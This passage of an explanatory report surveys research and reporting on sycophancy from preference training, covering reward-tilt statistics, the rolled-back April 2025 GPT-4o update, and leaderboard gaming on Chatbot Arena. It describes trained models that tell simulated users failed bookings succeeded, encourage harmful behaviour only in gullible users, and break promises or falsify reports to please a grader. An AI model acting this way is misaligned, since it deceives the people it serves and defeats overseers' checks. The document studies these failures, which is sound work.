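An index of 0 means that the assistant's claims always match its beliefs, or always contradict them, as a consistent liar's would. An index of 1 means that its claims are unrelated to its beliefs. Training raised the index by 0.285, and the assistant seemed to have lost its commitment to reporting the truth more than its knowledge of it.

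"Indifferent" is still a little too strong, because the facts had some influence on the trained assistant. It claimed the feature 98% of the time when the product had it and 68% when it did not. A multiple-choice probability is also an indirect measure of belief, and a model that says yes to nearly everything will usually score high on the index whatever the reason. The effect was much weaker outside the shop. Across 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, four types of misleading language became 8 to 10% more frequent, compared with 27 to 58% in the shop.

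In the same experiments, when the simulated customers gave their ratings after learning how the purchase had turned out, training made the assistants more useful to them instead of less. The raters had the same preferences in both cases and differed only in whether they knew the outcome.

### Which comparisons tilt a reward

Ordinary preference data falls between these extremes because raters can check some claims but not others. Shapira and colleagues worked out which comparisons in such a dataset can produce a reward that favours agreement.

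When a user is wrong about something, raters may compare two responses that agree with the user, two that correct the user, or one of each. Only the last kind of comparison, which the researchers call a mixed pair, determines how agreeing responses should score relative to corrections. The other two only rank responses within a group, so adding ten points to every agreeing response would leave the win rates within each group unchanged.

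They summarise these comparisons in a mixed-pair bias statistic:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing response, and the average is over responses the base model would produce. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, B equals the difference in average reward between the two groups, so a positive B means agreeing responses receive higher reward on average.

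B can have the opposite sign from a simple count of votes. In the earlier example with one outstanding correction in ten, agreement won 54% of the comparisons, but B is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.09. An auditor who counted votes would get the direction of the tilt wrong.

Raters never follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also proved how much error the result can tolerate. If all actual and predicted win rates on mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, a uniform 60% preference for agreement guarantees a positive tilt as long as the reward model's predictions are off by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average. For a 52% preference, the margin is only 0.7 points, so a slight bias in the raters may not carry over to the reward model.

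A second theorem gives the effect of training on behaviour. Let A be 1 for an agreeing response and 0 for a correcting one. Then, for responses drawn from the base model,

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(β × r)) / average of exp(β × r)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. In the earlier example of a 60% preference at β = 5, exp(β × r) is 7.59 for agreeing responses and 1 for corrections. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.59 − 1) ≈ 1.38 and the average is 2.98, which gives the same rise from 30% to 76%. The formula also holds for any other behaviour one can measure. Best-of-N follows a similar formula, with a response's rank among the base model's responses taking the place of its reward.

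The team then measured how much publicly available reward models favor agreement over correction. They took factual questions and either added a hint that the user held a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then compared the average scores. The agreeing responses scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The preference for agreement was slightly stronger when the user challenged the first answer than when the user suggested a wrong one.

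To test the prediction about behaviour, they separated the prompts with a positive tilt from those with a negative one and applied best-of-N to each group. As N grew, agreement rose where the tilt was positive and fell where it was negative. This is not very surprising, because they used the same scores to measure the tilt and to select responses. But they had measured the tilt on a different model's responses, so the result shows that the tilt carries over between models.

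On most prompts, then, the reward favoured correction, and optimisation made the model more truthful. The measurements also cover only finished reward models. They show that many of these models favour agreement on a substantial minority of questions, but not that raters' choices caused this. Establishing the cause requires examining the choices themselves.

### Agreement with users who are right

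Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), researchers at Meta, examined raters' choices in three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They object to much of the earlier work because an overall count of how often raters prefer agreement cannot show that people like flattery. When the user is right, a rater who prefers the agreeing response is rewarding accuracy.

Their grader, a language model, extracts each claim a user makes and labels its validity, for instance as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. It then rates the response from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation) and flags inappropriate agreement, meaning a failure to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The grader matched human verdicts on about 92% of the examples the team checked.

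They applied it to more than 41,000 cases from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators from five countries chose among four responses. The gap in this table is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in points |
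|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Two other language models, used as graders, also found a positive gap in all three datasets. If raters simply enjoyed flattery, the gap should persist when users are wrong. Whether it does depends on the dataset:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
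|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

Chatbot Arena fits the flattery explanation best, since its largest gap is on invalid moral claims. In HH-RLHF, raters rewarded agreement with valid factual claims much more than agreement with invalid moral ones. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred responses that pushed back on invalid moral claims. Raters in all three datasets also tended to reject responses that challenged a user who was right, which is a preference for accuracy.

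Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that preference data does not uniformly teach flattery. As further evidence, they note that preferred responses were only slightly more likely to show inappropriate agreement, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These figures offer limited reassurance because 80 to 87% of comparisons were ties, in which both responses showed inappropriate agreement or neither did. The reasoning about mixed pairs implies that these ties teach a reward model almost nothing about whether to favor inappropriate agreement.

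In HH-RLHF, the response with inappropriate agreement won 8.8% of all comparisons and lost 6.4%, a win rate of 58% when ties are left out. The same calculation gives 55% for Chatbot Arena and 50% for Community Alignment. The invented figure of 60% was therefore a little high for HH-RLHF and much too high for Community Alignment. At β = 5, the model that starts out agreeing 30% of the time would end up agreeing about 68% of the time if trained on HH-RLHF's preference, 56% on Chatbot Arena's and 32% on Community Alignment's.

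These projections are rough. The responses in each pair also differed in length, tone and quality, any of which may explain why one won. The grader also makes mistakes, and random mistakes would pull every win rate towards 50%, so the true preferences could be stronger. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on any of the three datasets, which would have been the most direct test.

Raters may also be rewarding warmth more than agreement on substance. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examines 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing. Training on these choices could still teach a model to accept bad framings if warm responses tend to accept them, even though the raters did not favor responses for doing so.

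*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) goes further in disputing that preferences are at fault. It tracks the same social forms of sycophancy through every released stage of three training pipelines, which is a sensible way to find out when the behaviour appears. However, sycophancy in the base models is hard to measure because they gave coherent, relevant responses only 15 to 48% of the time.

### Who judges, and in what role

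Raters had a different role in each of the three datasets. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena's voters were real users who chose the response they liked better. Community Alignment recruited annotators in order to study how people's values differ, which may have encouraged them to consider more than their own satisfaction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these roles explain part of the contrast. Shapira and colleagues similarly conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate responses to their own prompts.

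Across the datasets, the preference for validation was also stronger when users were defensive or had clearly made up their minds. In Chatbot Arena, when a user made an invalid claim but invited criticism, voters preferred the less agreeable response by 3.5 points. The stakes of the subject had no consistent effect. As they rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

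The comparison cannot isolate the raters' role, because the datasets differed in almost every other way too. HH-RLHF is mostly about facts, while Community Alignment contains more moral questions and more claims that users make about themselves. The four responses in Community Alignment were also often equally agreeable, so its annotators had less to choose between. Language does not seem to explain the difference, since the gap in Community Alignment's English portion was only 0.7 points.

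Community Alignment's annotators in the United States also showed the bias, preferring the more agreeable response to invalid factual claims by 10.1 points, though this figure comes from only 375 comparisons. On contested claims that users made about themselves, the same group preferred the less agreeable response by 14.2 points. The favourable overall result also calls for some caution because Meta researchers helped to create the dataset, and three of them co-wrote the comparison.

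If the raters' role matters, a supplier could bias the reward toward agreement by having people judge their own conversations, or by collecting many questions from users who want reassurance.

### Writing the bias into a rubric

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested whether written instructions can introduce the same bias when an LLM does the rating instead of a person. They started with about 3,600 values, such as empathy and thoroughness, that researchers had identified in real conversations with AI systems. They chose 20, including supportiveness, courtesy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an LLM judge favour sycophantic responses.

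They then asked another model, Claude Opus, to write a grading rubric for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rubrics still rewarded sycophancy. The one for social harmony favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison, each value also had a rubric that favoured its opposite.

The team trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately with each rubric for 1,000 steps. They used GRPO, which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On more than 3,300 test prompts, the models trained to emphasise a value showed inappropriate agreement 39.9% of the time, against 36.9% for those trained on its opposite, a difference of 2.95 points (the percentages are rounded). A model trained with a neutral judge did so 37.9% of the time.

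The difference had the same sign for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 points. The difference also grew during training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250 and 1.7 after 500, with no sign that it had stopped growing.

An effect of three points is modest, given that some of the rubrics included instructions to penalise disagreement. The researchers had also picked values likely to produce the effect. When they drew 20 values at random, some rubrics raised agreement and others lowered it, so rubrics do not generally encourage sycophancy. But the results show that an organisation can introduce the bias with instructions that sound benign. A company that asks for "supportive" responses may never notice that its rubric penalises correcting the user.

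Prompts, as well as training, can increase inappropriate agreement. In a third experiment, the researchers gave 14 finished models a one-paragraph description of the user immediately before the question. This raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points, more than the rubrics had, while a description of somebody else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

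Even without a description, the models differed in how often they agreed inappropriately. On the same test prompts, which the team had written to invite sycophancy, Claude 4.6 Opus did so about 0.2% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 48%. This gap is far larger than any effect the team measured, which suggests that how a developer trains its model matters more than the mild biases of an ordinary group of raters.

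## User ratings in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a training choice making a popular chatbot sycophantic is an update to GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The company published two explanations, and reporters later interviewed people who had worked on the model.

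### From the thumbs-up button to the rollback

OpenAI was already combining several rewards to train the model. For the April update, it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and trained it on fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not disclose how it weighted the rewards or describe the main one.

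Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI often tests small adjustments separately and then combines them, and an invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the main reward favours correcting a user's false belief by 0.5 points, and three changes each shift the total by 0.2 points towards agreement. For the model in the earlier examples, which starts out agreeing 30% of the time, training at β = 5 gives:

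| Changes included | Reward gap | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 3% |
| One | −0.3 | 9% |
| Two | −0.1 | 21% |
| All three | +0.1 | 41% |

An engineer who tested any one of the changes alone would see training reduce agreement from 30% to 9% and might reasonably approve that change. Only the changes together make the model more sycophantic than it was at the start.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose the version it released. The New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many candidates and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. Users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH,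 and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

The offline evaluations, which OpenAI runs without live users, also looked good. None of the ones OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, even though its public guide to model behavior, the Model Spec, ruled out flattery. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

The last check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge its behavior. OpenAI wrote that some testers thought the model felt slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and opened a Slack channel about it. If they are right, the warning was clearer than OpenAI's account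 suggests. OpenAI does acknowledge that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

OpenAI launched HH, a version of GPT-4o, because the users who had tried it liked it. Complaints about its flattery began at once. When someone mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

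The previous version, known as GG, dated from late March and had a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The rollback still left hundreds of millions of people using GG, because returning to an older version would have lost recent gains in maths, science and coding.

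OpenAI published no figures for how often HH endorsed false claims, so the evidence that accuracy declined consists of examples and the company's own description. A later section covers an experiment on political opinions that measured the persuasiveness and accuracy of two GPT-4o versions.

### Why the release tests missed it

OpenAI made one mistake in training, when it gave user approval too much influence, and another in choosing what to release. The release decision could have gone wrong even if the training reward had been sound, because releasing the candidate that users like best selects for approval regardless of what training rewarded. OpenAI could also have kept a model trained on a bad reward from reaching the public by measuring the reward's effect before launch.

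The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault because they measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to win approval should do well on such a test whether it is useful or flatters people.

Some invented numbers illustrate how little the A/B test could reveal about sycophancy. Suppose one update in five is harmfully sycophantic, and that good and sycophantic updates both pass the test 80% of the time. A pass then leaves the chance of sycophancy unchanged at 20%. If expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates but only 20% of good ones, their unease triples the odds of sycophancy from 1:4 to 3:4, raising the chance to 43%. OpenAI overruled the expert testing, which was less precise than the A/B test but was the one that provided information about this problem.

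It is still puzzling that the A/B testers liked HH when so many users complained within days. People judging one response at a time may enjoy a compliment without noticing that constant flattery would annoy them over a week. The users who complain in public may also differ from the rest. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI favoured the first kind of explanation, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would in future give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

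That would help if people eventually discovered that the chatbot had misled them. In the simulated shop described earlier, ratings that customers gave after learning how their purchase had turned out produced more useful assistants. But someone who never discovers the error can stay satisfied indefinitely. HH also won on daily return, which is already a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up.

### A technical misjudgement or a commercial incentive

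OpenAI presents the episode as a technical misjudgement, in which it combined changes that interacted badly, had no test for the resulting flattery and misread its users' feedback. It withdrew the update within days, which fits this account, since a company that wanted flattery whatever the consequences would probably not have done so.

Others see OpenAI as trying to keep its users. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. This was controversial among colleagues who did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, replied that the company looks at whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

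Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that relying on user feedback had significantly raised engagement, an increase that one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. The full report, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, traces the practice to GPT-4o's original release. ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on which ones they preferred. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions trained heavily this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but people liked them. Some employees warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe.

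Training on users' preferences began before April 2025, which complicates OpenAI's account even if the reward based on thumbs-up ratings was new. GG came from the same line of models, which may be why returning to it did not solve the problem.

Much of the reporting relies on anonymous employees, and the New York Times was suing OpenAI over copyright when it published its investigation. Nobody outside the company has seen the data showing which candidates increased usage or by how much. Still, OpenAI lists usage patterns among the results of its A/B tests, so the two newspapers and the company agree on the main point.

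The two readings are also compatible. The commercial incentive explains why OpenAI collected and trusted these signals, and the technical misjudgement explains why it did not notice what they were rewarding.

### Sycophancy and growth after April 2025

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and said it would announce even subtle changes. It did not promise to stop training on user ratings, but later said it had adjusted training so that they would not have too much influence.

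In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. OpenAI says it is unclear how far chatbots cause such crises.

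Many users found GPT-5 cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) attributes a fall in engagement to the reduction in sycophancy, though it gives no figures. Its author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a competitor.

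In December, under pressure from Google, Altman declared a "code red". He delayed other projects, including work on advertising, and asked for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT. According to Schechner and colleagues, he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of relying on these signals and could now benefit from them. An OpenAI spokeswoman told them that the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

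OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to switch to another. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, though Fortune (2026) estimated that this could still be about 100,000 people. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, officials said in internal meetings that the company was also retiring the model because its potential for harm had been hard to contain.

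GPT-5 suggests that OpenAI was willing to give up some user approval to make the chatbot safer. Within two months, the company was under pressure to win that approval back, and it will have to uphold the new sycophancy tests despite that pressure at every release.

### Manipulating only the users who can be manipulated

Average ratings can also hide harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this in simulated conversations, so no real user was at risk. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already undergone safety training, in four settings:

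- in therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence;
- in booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but users could not see the error message;
- in advice conversations, users were undecided about doing something harmful, and enjoyed it if they went ahead;
- in political conversations, users revealed their opinions through their questions.

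Other language models played the users and rated the responses. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, kept the highest and lowest rated, and trained the model to produce more like the highest rated and fewer like the lowest. Then they repeated the process with the updated model.

At first every simulated user gave "gameable" feedback, meaning that harmful tactics could win their approval. Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices and endorsed extreme political views. It had done almost none of this before training, except for giving some bad advice in the third setting.

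The team then made the therapy-style setting more realistic. Only 2% of users were gameable, while the rest preferred honest advice. The model also received a short memory of each user with clues to their character. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gameable users and to respond appropriately to everyone else. For example, a chef asked for help controlling his anger at his staff and his wife. The trained model suggested exploring the causes when the memory described him as independent, but blamed his family and staff and urged him to dominate them when it described him as gullible.

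Training would favour giving harmful responses only to gameable users because this raises average approval. Suppose a harmful response gains one point of approval from a gameable user and loses one from anyone else. If 2% of users are gameable, giving it to everyone would lower the average by 0.96 points, while giving it only to the 2% would raise the average by 0.02. The formula for the ideal result of RLHF also favours targeting. It reweights the possible responses to each prompt separately, and the user's memory is part of the prompt, so the proportion of gameable users does not affect the optimum. Real training has fewer examples to learn from when such users are rare, but 2% was enough here. In further tests with 50% gameable users, the model could also identify them from subtle differences in their first message or from their reply to its first response.

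Standard tests largely missed the problem. The table gives scores for models trained in the therapy-style setting, with higher scores being worse:

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| All users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Safety data mixed into training | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

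The model that targeted 2% of users looked slightly better than the original. Mixing in safety data improved the scores further but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy-style conversations, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data.

Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them, for instance by warning someone that reading subtitles throughout a film festival might be tiring. The filter was worse at detecting this than the lying.

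The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions that made the simulated users gameable. The experiment therefore cannot show how common such users are, or that OpenAI's model targeted anyone. It is relevant to ChatGPT because real users also vary in how gameable they are, and the chatbot remembers things about them. OpenAI reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. The sycophancy test that OpenAI promised to add to its release process might not catch a model that flatters only certain people.

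### Models that follow the grader

The models in these cases learned to produce whatever won approval. A more capable model might learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

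Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about what the grader and the developer prefer, using thousands of invented memos, articles and papers for each copy. One copy might learn that the automatic grader rewards double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, and the other would learn the reverse. The documents described these preferences but never showed a model acting on them. If the two copies then write code differently, their choice of quotation marks shows whose preference they follow.

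Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four saved stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before answering. The run targeted capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later stages increasingly favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and invented EU laws. Choices that did not involve the grader changed much less. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

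They then tested a situation with moral weight, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool but could finish its task only by using it. In the documents for each case, OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Stage of training | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
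| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late model already broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents. Documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task therefore changed little, but documents saying that it rewarded honesty made the model keep its promise most of the time. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the stages tested were not the finished o3 that OpenAI released. Training on so many documents may also have changed the models in other ways, though the researchers checked several alternative explanations and none accounted for the trend. Højmark and colleagues cite related signs from Anthropic, whose 2026 system cards report that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader might check. Monitoring of the model's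 internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model wrote nothing about it.

The interests of whoever supplies the feedback matter more when a model is reward-seeking. An ordinary bias in preference data affects a model through the responses that raters judged, but the o3 models changed their behaviour after reading about a grader's preferences, without receiving any reward for following them. A similar model that had read about a retailer's business might infer that the retailer wants sales, and exaggerate a product's benefits in situations the retailer had never rated. No one has tested this with a commercial feedback supplier, and the documents in the experiment stated the grader's wishes far more plainly than a company usually would. The 9% figure also suggests a remedy, since the same model was mostly honest when it believed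 its grader valued honesty. But a developer could rely on that only where the model expected to be graded and believed that the grader cared about the truth.

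## Public leaderboards: Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

OpenAI collected its ratings from people using its own product. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, people choose between responses from competing companies' models without knowing which model wrote which. The pressure to win approval comes from the companies, since they benefit from beating their competitors and the voters gain nothing from the result.

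### From votes to a ranking

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models respond, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie. The Arena then fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes, much as a developer does when training a reward model, but it scores each AI model rather than each response. The calculation can compare two models that have never been paired by linking them through shared opponents. On the scale, which comes from chess, a 10-point lead means winning about 51% of votes, and a 100-point lead means winning 64%.

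Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, wrote that by April 2025 people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* describes the rankings as influencing funding, launches and publicity. But the votes record which response people preferred, which is not necessarily the factually correct one (The Next Web, 2026).

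### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. This version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* noted that it was not the one available to the public. In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, the researcher Nathan Lambert criticised Meta for not releasing the model behind its main marketing claim.

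In a response that Willison reproduced, the Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference", and that Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected. They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the public version to the site. Meta replied that it had optimised the experimental version for conversation and that it often tried several variants.

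On 12 April the public version ranked 32nd. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) cautioned that the scores were often very close, so a fall of 30 places sounds worse than it was. The two ranks don't show which version was more accurate, but they do suggest that a company can gain many places by tuning a model for Arena voters.

Surge AI, which competes with the Arena and sells human feedback to AI developers, said the experimental Maverick answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis. Surge AI's staff also checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, roughly the rate expected if the votes were random. This result is hard to interpret because many pairs of responses are close in quality and the company has an interest in finding fault.

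### How the best of many tests inflates a score

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main Arena before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting those on the Arena's separate leaderboard for image questions. Google had tested ten. A company could see how each variant scored and publish only the best result. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and has its own models on the leaderboard.

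Publishing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every variant is equally good. Suppose each variant would win exactly half its contests in the long run. Chance alone then gives its score a standard error of about

(400 / ln 10) × 2 / √n ≈ 347 / √n points

after n votes, ignoring ties. At 3,000 votes this is 6.3 points. The highest of 27 such scores will, on average, be about two standard errors above the true value, or 13 points too high. Other combinations give:

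| Equally good variants tested | Average inflation, 1,000 votes each | Average inflation, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model to the live Chatbot Arena site twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

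LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error on the identical copies overlapped. With margins of around 20 points either way, two identical models' scores would differ by about 12 points on average. But a company that can publish whichever score is higher benefits from this noise.

The more important dispute was over how much the practice inflates scores. Singh and colleagues are inconsistent about their own simulation, reporting a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena estimated a gain of 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table. It added that the inflation disappears as the published model collects fresh votes. If a model gets as many votes after its release as before, about half the inflation will be gone.

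The Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the larger figures come from mixing luck with real differences between variants, and that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. The distinction is sound, but real differences are the greater concern if approval and accuracy diverge. Suppose 27 variants differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 25 points. The favourite would score nearly 50 points above the average variant, and new votes would not remove that gain. Users benefit if the favourite is more accurate, but if its answers are only longer or warmer, the company has used the Arena to select for persuasiveness, even though the score correctly measures how much voters like the model.

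### Who gets the votes as data

Testing on the Arena also gives companies data to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. Several policies contributed to this:

- the Arena showed some models far more often than others, with a daily maximum of 34% of contests for a Google or OpenAI model and 3.3% for one from the start-up Reka;
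- each extra private variant brought in more prompts;
- a company that served its own model could record every prompt sent to it, while a developer whose model ran on someone else's servers could request only a fifth of the data;
- the Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, though it listed only 47 as retired.

The team tested the value of Arena data by training versions of a model on the same number of examples but with different shares from the Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. It did little to improve the other abilities they tested, which suggests that the model had mostly learned to do well on the Arena.

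LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much among human voters. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings correlate closely with the Arena's. That makes a gain among human voters plausible, but a test can rank ordinary models correctly and still overrate one trained on similar prompts.

LMArena also said that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models, at 8.9% of the data, separately from open-weight models. Together, the two groups make up 38.6%.

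LMArena replied that its testing was fair because the policy had been public since March 2024, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself, and any company could submit as many variants as the system had room for. Even applied equally, that last rule favours companies that can afford to build dozens of variants. LMArena also said it showed the best models more often because users prefer them.

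### Rewarding length and formatting

The Arena's operators had already found that voters respond to more than content. For LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group then running the site added style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(a − b + γ × z)

Here a and b are the two models' scores, z is a difference in style between their responses, and γ is how strongly that difference affects votes. For length, z depends on the difference relative to the combined length, so a 20-token difference counts for much more between responses of 20 and 40 tokens than between responses of 500 and 520. Fitting the model scores and γ together gives an estimate of how each model would do if all responses had the same style.

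Length had a γ of 0.249, while lists, headings and bold text had 0.031 or less. Because LMSYS standardised these differences, a response that is longer by one standard deviation would beat an otherwise equal one about 56% of the time. Controlling for length and formatting together changed the rankings considerably:

| Model | Overall rank, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
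|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |

The small, inexpensive models at the top of the table had ranked there partly because of their style. LMSYS acknowledged that the correction could penalize real improvements, such as when a response is longer because it explains its reasoning.

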